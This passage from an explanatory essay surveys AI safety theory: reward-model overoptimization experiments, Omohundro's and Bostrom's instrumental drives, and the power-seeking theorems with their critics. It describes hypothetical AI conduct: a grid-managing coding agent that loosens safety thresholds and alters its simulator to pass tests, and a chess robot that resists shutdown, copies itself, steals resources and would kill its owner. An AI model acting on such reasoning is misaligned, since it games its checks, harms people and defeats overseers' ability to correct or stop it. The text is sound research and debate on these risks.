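A normal factory can bring the second term to zero by making 15 widgets on average. The first term is zero only if production never varies, which almost never happens in a normal factory. So although the target is ordinary, the AI has a reason to push the variance unusually low. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers and remove people who could interfere. Other scores that peak at 15 create the same incentive, even if they don't use a square, because they also penalize variation around the peak.

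Suppose ordinary production has a standard deviation of 2 widgets, which gives an expected score of −4. If spare machines reduce the standard deviation to 0.5, the score rises to −0.25, a gain of 3.75 points. Controlling the whole supply chain might then reduce the standard deviation to 0.01 and raise the score to −0.0001, a further gain of less than 0.25. If the objective subtracted even one point for taking control of other companies, the takeover would be a bad choice. Armstrong's argument therefore works for a system that maximizes only this score, and it is weaker for systems whose designers deliberately limit how hard they optimize.

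He also explains that people rarely notice the problem in everyday life because the things they leave unsaid mostly stay the same or improve along with the things they ask for. If you ask a driver to get you to the airport as fast as possible, for example, you don't usually add that you want to arrive alive. In the same way, a person whose heart is beating is usually alive and reasonably well. But a system that searches hard enough for ways to keep a heart beating may find some that don't keep the person healthy.

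### How much a safe objective must contain

One response to this problem is to write a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy ask how much information about human preferences an objective would need before a very capable agent could safely maximize it. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

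They distinguish acting at random from optimizing a random goal. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score for what its cameras see might rearrange the world to produce high-scoring images. In their model, the danger therefore comes from competence. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

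Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of optimizing an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p reflects the need for the objective to identify many acceptable outcomes, in case most of them turn out to be impossible.

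Suppose the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a developer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that an adequate plan might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But D is that large only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare, so the problem of how to count them returns.

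It also assumes that the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other, which is false of human preferences. People who dislike suffocating in one city will dislike it in another. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and they argue that the requirement would probably still be enormous. But they treat the groups as independent of each other and leave a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

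Marklund and colleagues' example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is more persuasive than the number of terabytes. The agent is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Developers can rule out this trick once they notice it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

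They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, however tight the limit on how much information an objective can carry, some objective within that limit improves on the starting point when optimized to some moderate level. Together with the danger of full-strength optimization, this suggests that optimizing the same proxy harder could first improve results and then worsen them.

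### What happens when models optimize a proxy harder

Experiments with language models show this pattern. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models as proxies for the gold model, using its judgments, and optimized a language model's answers against them. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

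For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it originally gave. The values of α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at some distance d and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that don't train a separate reward model, and the same formula fitted those results.

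The mechanism in these experiments differs slightly from Russell's. A reward model makes errors, and a harder search finds more of the answers that the model scores too highly. This can happen without any shared resource, so the experiments support the general warning about proxies more than they test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, which is 13 bits of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. The highest gold score a proxy could achieve grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Using 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, increases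 that square root by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let a model move further from its starting point only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, because moving it further risks optimizing the proxy's errors.

The decline can be large in realistic training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy written lists of criteria, with a weaker model as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger model grade the answers. On difficult medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the judges grew from 29 percentage points to 44. On research questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

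This happens partly because generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many of the lists, so a model can learn one superficial trick and use it everywhere. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step. With about half of them missing, the score on research questions fell by 16.4 points. The stronger judge could be wrong too, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the other judge's score rose. The damage in these experiments was to the quality of written answers.

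Some researchers describe the decline as close to inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stronger optimization systematically pushes a model towards whatever its evaluator cannot detect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this always happens. A proxy that rates every answer exactly ten points too high is inaccurate but still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the kinds of answer that optimization finds. The paper cites earlier theoretical work that describes cases of steady improvement and immediate decline, as well as the familiar rise and fall.

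An overall score can also hide the kind of damage Russell described. *CriticHack* (2026) trained simulated robots using rewards based on their camera images, and measured the results directly from the state of the simulator. As training continued, the robots completed their tasks more often, but one kind of failure also became more common, which checking only for a fall in the success rate would have missed.

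## The basic drives, step by step

A strong optimizer can harm people as a side effect of neglecting a variable. According to the argument, it can also harm them by pursuing means that help with almost any goal. The best-known illustration is a chess robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the robot one goal, to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot takes whichever action it expects to produce the most wins. Its goal doesn't mention people, money or electricity, yet he argues that it would resist its owners, break into computers and rob banks.

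### The derivation

The derivation starts with self-improvement. A better search algorithm takes time to write once, but it helps in every later game. Suppose a rewrite takes as long as 20 games and raises the robot's win rate from 50% to 60%. The robot gives up 10 wins and makes them up over the next 100 games, so the rewrite is worthwhile if the robot expects to play more than 100 games afterward. To work this out, the robot must represent its own program and predict how a change would affect its play. It must also be able to make the change.

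A careless rewrite could change the robot's goal, and every later version would then pursue the wrong one. Omohundro points out that designers may also have left the goal implicit in an algorithm. The robot therefore has a reason to work out exactly what its goal is and record it where later versions can check it. If it wants to win at both chess and checkers, it also has to decide how many wins at one are worth a win at the other. Weighing everything it wants this way gives it a utility function, the numerical scale that an expected-utility maximizer uses. All of this requires the robot to be able to identify its goals from its own workings and foresee that later versions will make changes too.

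The robot is then supposed to remove inconsistencies from its choices until it behaves like an expected-utility maximizer. This step relies on a separate argument about exploitation. Critics have attacked that argument more than any other part of the derivation.

The robot protects its goal because it judges every future by the goal it has now. Suppose someone offers to make it care about checkers as well, so that it would win 600 games of each instead of 1,000 games of chess. The present robot makes the decision and counts only chess wins, so it resists the change as a loss of 400 wins, even though the altered robot would count 1,200. To resist for this reason, the robot must represent its goal as something that people can change and that will determine what it does later.

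The robot has a similar reason to protect itself, since it can't win without power. Suppose it expects 1,000 more wins and thinks there is a 20% chance that its owner will unplug it for good today. Preventing this is worth 200 wins, so the robot will guard the plug if doing so loses it fewer than 200. If the chance is only 0.5%, guarding the plug is worth 5 wins, so the robot won't do it if the time spent would lose it 10. If the owner keeps trying to unplug it, Omohundro argues, the robot will want to stop the owner permanently, because its goal gives no negative weight to murder. It will also have a reason to keep copies of itself elsewhere.

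More processors let the robot search further ahead, and money buys chess books and tutors. The sooner the robot gets these things, the longer it can use them. It will trade for them or steal them, depending on which it expects to produce more wins. To work this out, the robot needs only a causal model of the world, a representation of what leads to what. It has to know that money leads to tutoring and tutoring to wins, but not that it is a machine somebody could switch off or copy.

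The robot also has a reason to use its resources efficiently. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, it should divide a resource among its uses so that a little more would add the same benefit in any of them. Suppose x hours of studying openings add 6√x wins and y hours of studying endgames add 8√y. The best division of 100 hours is 36 for openings and 64 for endgames. At that point, an extra hour of either would add about half a win. This division gives 100 wins, compared with about 99 for an even split.

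| Drive | What the robot must represent | Needs a self-model? |
|---|---|---|
| Improving itself | Its own program and how changes affect its play | Yes |
| Making its goal explicit | Its own goal and future versions of itself | Yes |
| Approaching expected-utility maximization | Inconsistencies in its own preferences | Yes, unless competitors supply the pressure |
| Protecting its goal | Its goal as a cause of its later actions | Yes |
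| Protecting itself | Its later actions as dependent on a machine that can stop | Yes, but a simple one |
| Acquiring resources | How resources lead to wins | No |
| Using resources efficiently | What each use of a resource adds | Only for its internal workings |

Self-protection is a borderline case. A robot could learn from records of past games that the wins stop whenever a certain plug comes out, and guard that plug without representing it as its own power supply. But it would have no reason to guard against a software update that would also stop the wins, unless it had learned about updates too.

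### Exceptions

Omohundro gives three cases in which a system would want to change its own goal, all because the goal exists as a physical record. In one, the goal is about the record itself. A system that wants its stored goal to read zero for as long as possible should overwrite that goal with zero. In another, a system short of memory might delete parts of its goal that it never expects to use.

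The third case, which he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman, is about threats. A system might deter attackers by giving itself a new desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and letting them see the change. A bluff wouldn't work against an attacker who could inspect the system's goals, so the change has to be real. The system would then keep the desire after the danger had passed.

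In 2013, Omohundro added cases in which a system accepts a new goal because the alternative is worse. A very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would give up some of its original goals rather than be destroyed. He regards the exceptions as rare and artificial, but this one may be common. A system whose developer will shut it down unless it accepts retraining is in much the same position as the defeated military system, at least while it cannot prevent the shutdown.

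The exact wording of a goal also matters. Suppose the robot keeps count of its wins in a register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing chess, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win actual games.

### What "unless counteracted" concedes

Omohundro expects the drives to be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which weakens the claim that strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target. The most direct way to counteract a drive is to change the goal, and he recommends adding terms that give weight to other people's interests. But a goal with those terms is a different target, so if they can make the robot safe, the danger depends on the target and the claim covers only targets without suitable terms.

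A defender can reply that suitable terms are very hard to write. If guarding the plug is worth 200 wins to the robot, a penalty of 50 wins for disobeying its owner won't stop it. A large penalty for touching the owner might only lead the robot to lock the door. These are good reasons to expect designers to make mistakes, but how often they make them depends on their methods, which the derivation doesn't cover.

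People could also counteract the drives without changing the goal. Omohundro compares the chess robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, and notes that laws and enforcement usually keep sociopaths from causing harm. He proposes something similar for machines. This could work as long as the enforcers are stronger than the robot, but the thesis is about systems that might be stronger than any enforcer.

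### Bostrom's list

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources. The list omits becoming an expected-utility maximizer, so it doesn't depend on the disputed argument about exploitation. He claims that achieving these goals would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Just before this, he makes a stronger claim, writing "almost any" intelligent agent instead of "many". Neither he nor Omohundro measures how wide the range is, which later researchers tried to do with formal proofs.

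Bostrom attaches conditions to every drive on his list, so whether an agent has a given drive depends on its situation. Software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so he considers keeping the goal more fundamental than self-preservation. Better technology has to be worth the resources needed to develop it and learn to use it. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also become less useful over time, as it does for the young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

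His argument about resources is strongest for a superintelligence that has no rivals and can easily send self-copying probes into space. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use material from elsewhere to build defenses and compute better plans. If its goal was to make just 32 paperclips, it could keep using more resources to check that it had made them, as long as checking didn't mean giving up anything it cared about. An agent that couldn't travel through space easily might find that expansion took more resources than it was worth, and one that arrived late might find that others had already taken everything.

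### From exploitable to expected-utility maximizer

Omohundro argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) that self-improvement leads systems towards the kind of rational agent described in economics. His later talk illustrates the reasoning with a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Starting in Memphis, this person would pay to travel to Chicago, then New York, then back to Memphis, ending up where they started with less money. Competition and natural selection act against such weaknesses only when somebody is there to exploit them. A system examining its own design could look for every possible weakness and remove it, if doing so did not take too many resources. Omohundro called the convergence towards rational agents a conjecture in *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides from his company, Self-Aware Systems.

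The example shows that circular preferences can be costly, but expected-utility maximization requires more than avoiding them. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
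- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, the agent will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the odds of A are good enough, but not when they are bad enough.

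The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that an agent can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences. In *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023), he imagines an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But it might still have no preference after the dollar is added, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

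A trader could try to exploit this by offering the album for the egg, then offering the egg back for the album and a dollar. An agent that accepted both trades would end up with the egg and one dollar less. It can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg it gave up, so it refuses the second trade and keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent against every trick of this kind. He also proves that following the rule never requires the agent to go against its preferences if it knows in advance which trades it will face, can reason backwards from later choices, and has transitive strict preferences.

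The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness as a requirement of rationality, replies to this proposal that the agent has no reason to refuse the second trade. The egg without a fee is no longer available, and none of the agent's remaining options is better than the egg minus a dollar. On his view, a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, so an option it gave up earlier shouldn't matter.

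Even if this is right about rationality, the prediction about AI still doesn't follow. Omohundro expects a system to remove inconsistencies because they leave it worse off. A system that follows Thornley's rule loses nothing through its preferential gaps, so it has no such reason to remove them.

The dispute also affects self-protection. Suppose the chess robot prefers 11 wins to 10. Thornley points out that if its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't be neutral between shutdown and both results, because if shutdown is exactly as good as 10 wins, 11 wins must be better than shutdown. With preferential gaps, the robot could prefer 11 wins to 10 and still have no preference between either result and shutdown. Designers might therefore be able to build a useful system that has no reason to resist being turned off.

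Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the exploitation argument does work for completeness when the aim is to predict behavior, but notes that nobody has one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a risk no matter how small it is, but this is not a guaranteed loss. He also doubts that advanced systems would remove every exploitable weakness. Three company directors who each have consistent preferences can vote by majority for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, yet boards still decide by majority vote. Checking every preference also takes computation that a system could use for something else. Most real exploitation relies on force or deception, and consistent preferences don't protect against either.

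Bales's most damaging point against the derivation is that removing an inconsistency can conflict with protecting a goal. Suppose the traveler with circular preferences is an AI designing its successor. It could make the successor consistent by having it prefer Memphis to Chicago. But the successor might then pay to move from Chicago to Memphis, though the present AI prefers Chicago. The present AI therefore has a reason to leave the inconsistency in place.

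Bales thinks a weaker conclusion is plausible. The risk of exploitation may push advanced systems somewhat closer to expected-utility maximization, especially when someone is likely to exploit them. But even the full conclusion would predict very little by itself, because any behavior can be described as maximizing some utility function. Someone who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple might want each item at a different time.

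To predict self-protection or resource gathering, we also need to know something about the system's goals. Bales suggests that these behaviors are likely when a goal is broad, such as gaining a point for every chess game won, with no limit on when or where the system plays or how many games it wins. Omohundro gave his chess robot a goal of this kind. The robot can work out that guarding the plug is worth 200 wins even if some of its other preferences are incomplete. A robot that cared only about winning its current game could be a perfect expected-utility maximizer and still have little reason to stop its owner from switching it off afterwards.

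## What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to measure how widely instrumental convergence holds. It proves that in many simplified worlds, for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown.

### Keeping options open

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A Markov decision process is like a one-player board game. In each state, the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy specifies what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate γ, between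 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward starting from the state − reward of the state itself)

The definition of power subtracts the state's own reward because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

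Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the off state. A robot that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because it can choose the state with the higher reward, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3. Power in this narrow sense measures how many different goals an agent could achieve and doesn't involve control over anyone else.

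Turner and colleagues compare two actions by taking a reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the futures that the first action makes possible include a copy of all those that the second makes possible, but with different states. Suppose also that the agent can reach these futures only through these two actions. Then at least as many of the shuffled reward functions favor the first action as favor the second. The proof pairs each reward function that favors the second action with one that favors the first, obtained by swapping the rewards between the original states and their copies. "Most" in this theorem therefore means at least half of the shuffled versions that favor one action over the other, with each version counted once.

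Few environments are symmetrical enough to meet this condition exactly. A second theorem needs less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximize their long-run average reward. It implies that such agents tend not to stay forever in any one particular state, whether that is shutdown or standing on a particular spot in a room. A robot can cross the spot and move on, but it can't leave shutdown, so most goals favor avoiding shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, running into a nearby ghost leads to a single game-over screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

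However, the option with more power isn't always the better choice for most goals. In one example, the first road leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and the second to one with a power of 2/3, yet the second road is better for two-thirds of reward functions. The extra option on the first road raises its power, which is an average over goals, but for most goals that option isn't worth the detour.

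### The simplest case

Suppose an agent must end up in one of n + 1 states, one of which is shutdown, and can reach any of them at no cost. We draw each state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have no chance of happening. Every state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, and shutdown is best with probability 1/(n + 1). This gives:

probability that the best state lies outside shutdown = n/(n + 1)

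With one alternative to shutdown, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 50%. With nine it is 90%, and with 999 it is 99.9%. The result depends on the other assumptions, but not on the shape of the distribution.

Suppose designers instead fix the reward for shutdown at 0.99, while the other rewards are still drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With ten alternatives, shutdown is best about 90% of the time, because all ten draws have to fall below 0.99 and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.90. With 1,000 alternatives, shutdown is best less than one time in 20,000. A high reward for shutdown can therefore work when the agent has few alternatives but fail when it has many, unless it is higher than any other reward the agent could get.

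The independence of the rewards matters even more. If the 999 alternatives always have the same reward as each other, they count as one alternative, and the probability falls from 99.9% to 1/2. The agent must also give weight to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next state affects its choice, so the number of states beyond that one is irrelevant.

Turner and colleagues limit their theorems to optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some shuffled versions of it are more likely than others. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

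### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

An earlier model does include resources. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. They ask what the agent will do in a region whose state doesn't affect its utility, such as the one where humans live.

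Suppose the agent can extract resources from that region and recover whatever it uses to do so, as when solar panels generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. If it has enough spare resources to start, at least one of its best plans involves extracting them, since it loses nothing. If the extra resources also allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve without them, every best plan involves taking them. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if the region's state can change the agent's total utility by at most 5 points, and the resources would add more than 5 points elsewhere, every best plan still involves taking them.

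The main example is a universe of bits, each set to 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit. Suppose there are four bits in a region it doesn't care about and ten in the other regions, all 0 and equally valuable. Using only those ten, the agent can destroy five and flip the other five to get five 1s. If it also destroys all four bits in the region it doesn't care about, it can flip four of the ten, then destroy three of the remaining six and flip the other three, for a total of seven 1s.

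The agent may interfere even with a region it cares about. If it also values 1s in the four-bit region, it will turn nearly every bit there into a 1 or destroy the bit for energy, whatever arrangement the inhabitants preferred.

This model shows why an agent would take resources, which Turner and colleagues leave as a conjecture. It also doesn't require counting goals, because the theorems apply to any agent that meets the conditions, whether or not its goal is typical. But the conditions are demanding, because the agent must find the best possible plan and extra resources must never be a burden to it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent threats to the agent only crudely.

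### Decision rules that do not maximize

Real systems rarely find optimal policies, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power doesn't require optimality. It simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost kills him, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table shows how several decision rules behave across the six possible orders.

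| Decision rule | Orders where survival is likelier | Ties | Orders where death is likelier | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pick the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignore the values and pick at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always pick the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

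The first four rules have the same average because they distinguish the ghost from the fruit only by value. Each rule therefore picks each outcome a third of the time across the six orders, and two of the three outcomes involve survival.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if, whenever a goal makes the rule produce one kind of outcome, shuffling that goal can make the rule produce another kind. If each goal that leads to death has n shuffled versions of its own that lead to survival, then at least n/(n + 1) of all the versions favor survival or are neutral. This is the same fraction as in the simplest case, but it now holds for any fixed set of values and for many rules besides maximization. One such rule is quantilization, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of options and which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative.

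The theorem therefore depends on how easily a system can be redirected to different goals, not on how hard it optimizes. Making a system settle for "good enough" doesn't remove the tendency to seek power. The theorem also gives no reason to think that optimizing harder makes a system more dangerous, since even the rule that ignores its values has the same average chance of survival as the maximizer.

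Strength still matters, because a system has to be able to reach the outcomes. The random rule picks an outcome at random and then brings it about, which takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. They also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game with many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never got out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it leave. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game, so changing its rewards can send it to many places. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable in general. That seems plausible, because people want systems they can use for many tasks.

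What the goals are about also matters. Suppose that at the start of Montezuma's Revenge, climbing down the ladder is the only one of the player's five actions that avoids death. If the goals are about where the player ends up, most favor climbing down. If they are about the actions, four-fifths favor one of the four actions that lead to death.

### Random desires produce only weak biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a less worrying conclusion from similar premises. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving each way the world could turn out an independent random value. He also lets Sia care about how she reaches a result, so no two actions lead to exactly the same world.

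In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose action A leads to one outcome for certain, while B and C each lead to one of four outcomes with equal probability, and all nine outcomes are different. If we draw the value of each outcome from the same bell curve, the expected value of B is an average of four draws, so it varies only half as much as the value of A. A is then the best action about 40% of the time, compared with about 30% each for B and C, and it is also the worst about 40% of the time.

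Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her current desires and towards actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources. Improving her own mind might leave more to chance, because she can't be sure what she would choose afterwards. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

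He also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but becoming one would take too much time and might not work, so he doesn't try. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as quickly as possible, building advanced technology first would delay the milk.

The main weakness of Gallow's argument is the way he samples desires. If every possible world gets an independent value, Sia might love one world and hate another that differs from it by a grain of sand. Most goals that people discuss aren't like this. An agent that wants paperclips values all worlds with the same number of paperclips equally, and metal and energy help it reach better worlds from almost any starting point. The weak biases Gallow finds therefore depend on a particular measure over goals, as do the stronger tendencies that Turner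 and colleagues find. But Gallow does show that if we know only that an agent is rational, and nothing about its goals, we can't predict that it will gather resources.

### When positions can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to keep what is right in the argument while assuming less. He describes a position by the lotteries an agent can bring about from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities can come from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, doesn't rule out any goals and excludes complete indifference. Tarsney considers four ways one position can give more power than another.

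| What the more powerful position offers | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
| Lotteries that go beyond the other's in every direction | Almost certain to choose it |
| A relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose it |
| Lotteries that go beyond a relabeled copy in every direction | More likely to choose it than the other |

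With some idealization, the first definition covers survival. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it survives, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options. The definition also covers free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money or computing power might fit the second definition if they make the agent better at achieving any goal. Such an agent would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain the extra power.

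Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one position rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions can avoid this problem. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

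An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a value of 1 and the last a value of 0. It prefers A, where it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected value of 1, to B, where the expected value is about 0.92. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers B, with an expected value of 0.25, to A, with about 0.11. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position most agents would choose. A single numerical measure of power would still rank A and B, and predictions based on that ranking would be wrong for some permitted distributions of goals.

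An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the example would then get an expected value of 1, so neither would prefer A or B. Since expected values change smoothly with probabilities, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still refuse it if it already expects an excellent result or if trying to get it would sacrifice too much. Where many agents hold each other in check and none can get close to absolute power, we can predict much less from the theorems. This fits the thesis about strong optimization fairly well, because the thesis concerns systems that might be able to get such power.

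### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion that AI could cause a catastrophe. He concentrates on Turner and colleagues' theorems and distinguishes several grades of goal pursuit, the strongest of which would permanently disempower humanity.

He objects that the theorems address the wrong question. They suggest that an agent would avoid shutdown, which explains why people might fail to stop a system that was trying to disempower them, but they don't show that a system would try to do this. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want such a position to help people or save the whales.

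This is right about Turner and colleagues' theorems, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares do show an agent taking resources from a region it cares about too little. Their result shifts the dispute to whether real systems will care enough about what happens to people. Tarsney adds that gaining power, in his sense, needn't take power from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping the others suggest, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't yield, one agent can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when this would lead an agent to disempower others.

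In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. Suppose there are nine end states outside Dreamland and 991 inside it. The counting argument used to predict that agents will avoid shutdown also implies that the best of the 1,000 states lies in Dreamland 99.1% of the time. If most agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would stay out because they see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, counting states doesn't tell us what agents will do.

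The best reply is to accept that agents wouldn't go to Dreamland and to count only the differences that matter to the agent. If all 991 states in Dreamland are equally valuable to it, they count as one, and the best state lies outside Dreamland with probability 9/10. An agent with a goal about paperclips cares about many differences in the outside world, but not about which sheep it counts in Dreamland. The argument for avoiding shutdown therefore still holds for goals about the outside world. But on this reply we can't predict an agent's behavior without knowing anything about its goals, because we have to know which differences it cares about before we can count them.

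Thorstad also argues that relabeling rewards reveals little about any actual agent. An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, even if most shuffled versions of its values would favor staying on. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise points out that the theorems describe tendencies across possible goals, not facts about a particular agent. The shuffled versions matter only if the agent could easily have had those values instead. Thorstad gives the example of helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, rather than robbing her, which he values at −100. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her doesn't make him any more likely to have turned out a criminal. He thinks a superintelligent system with reasonably good training could similarly learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

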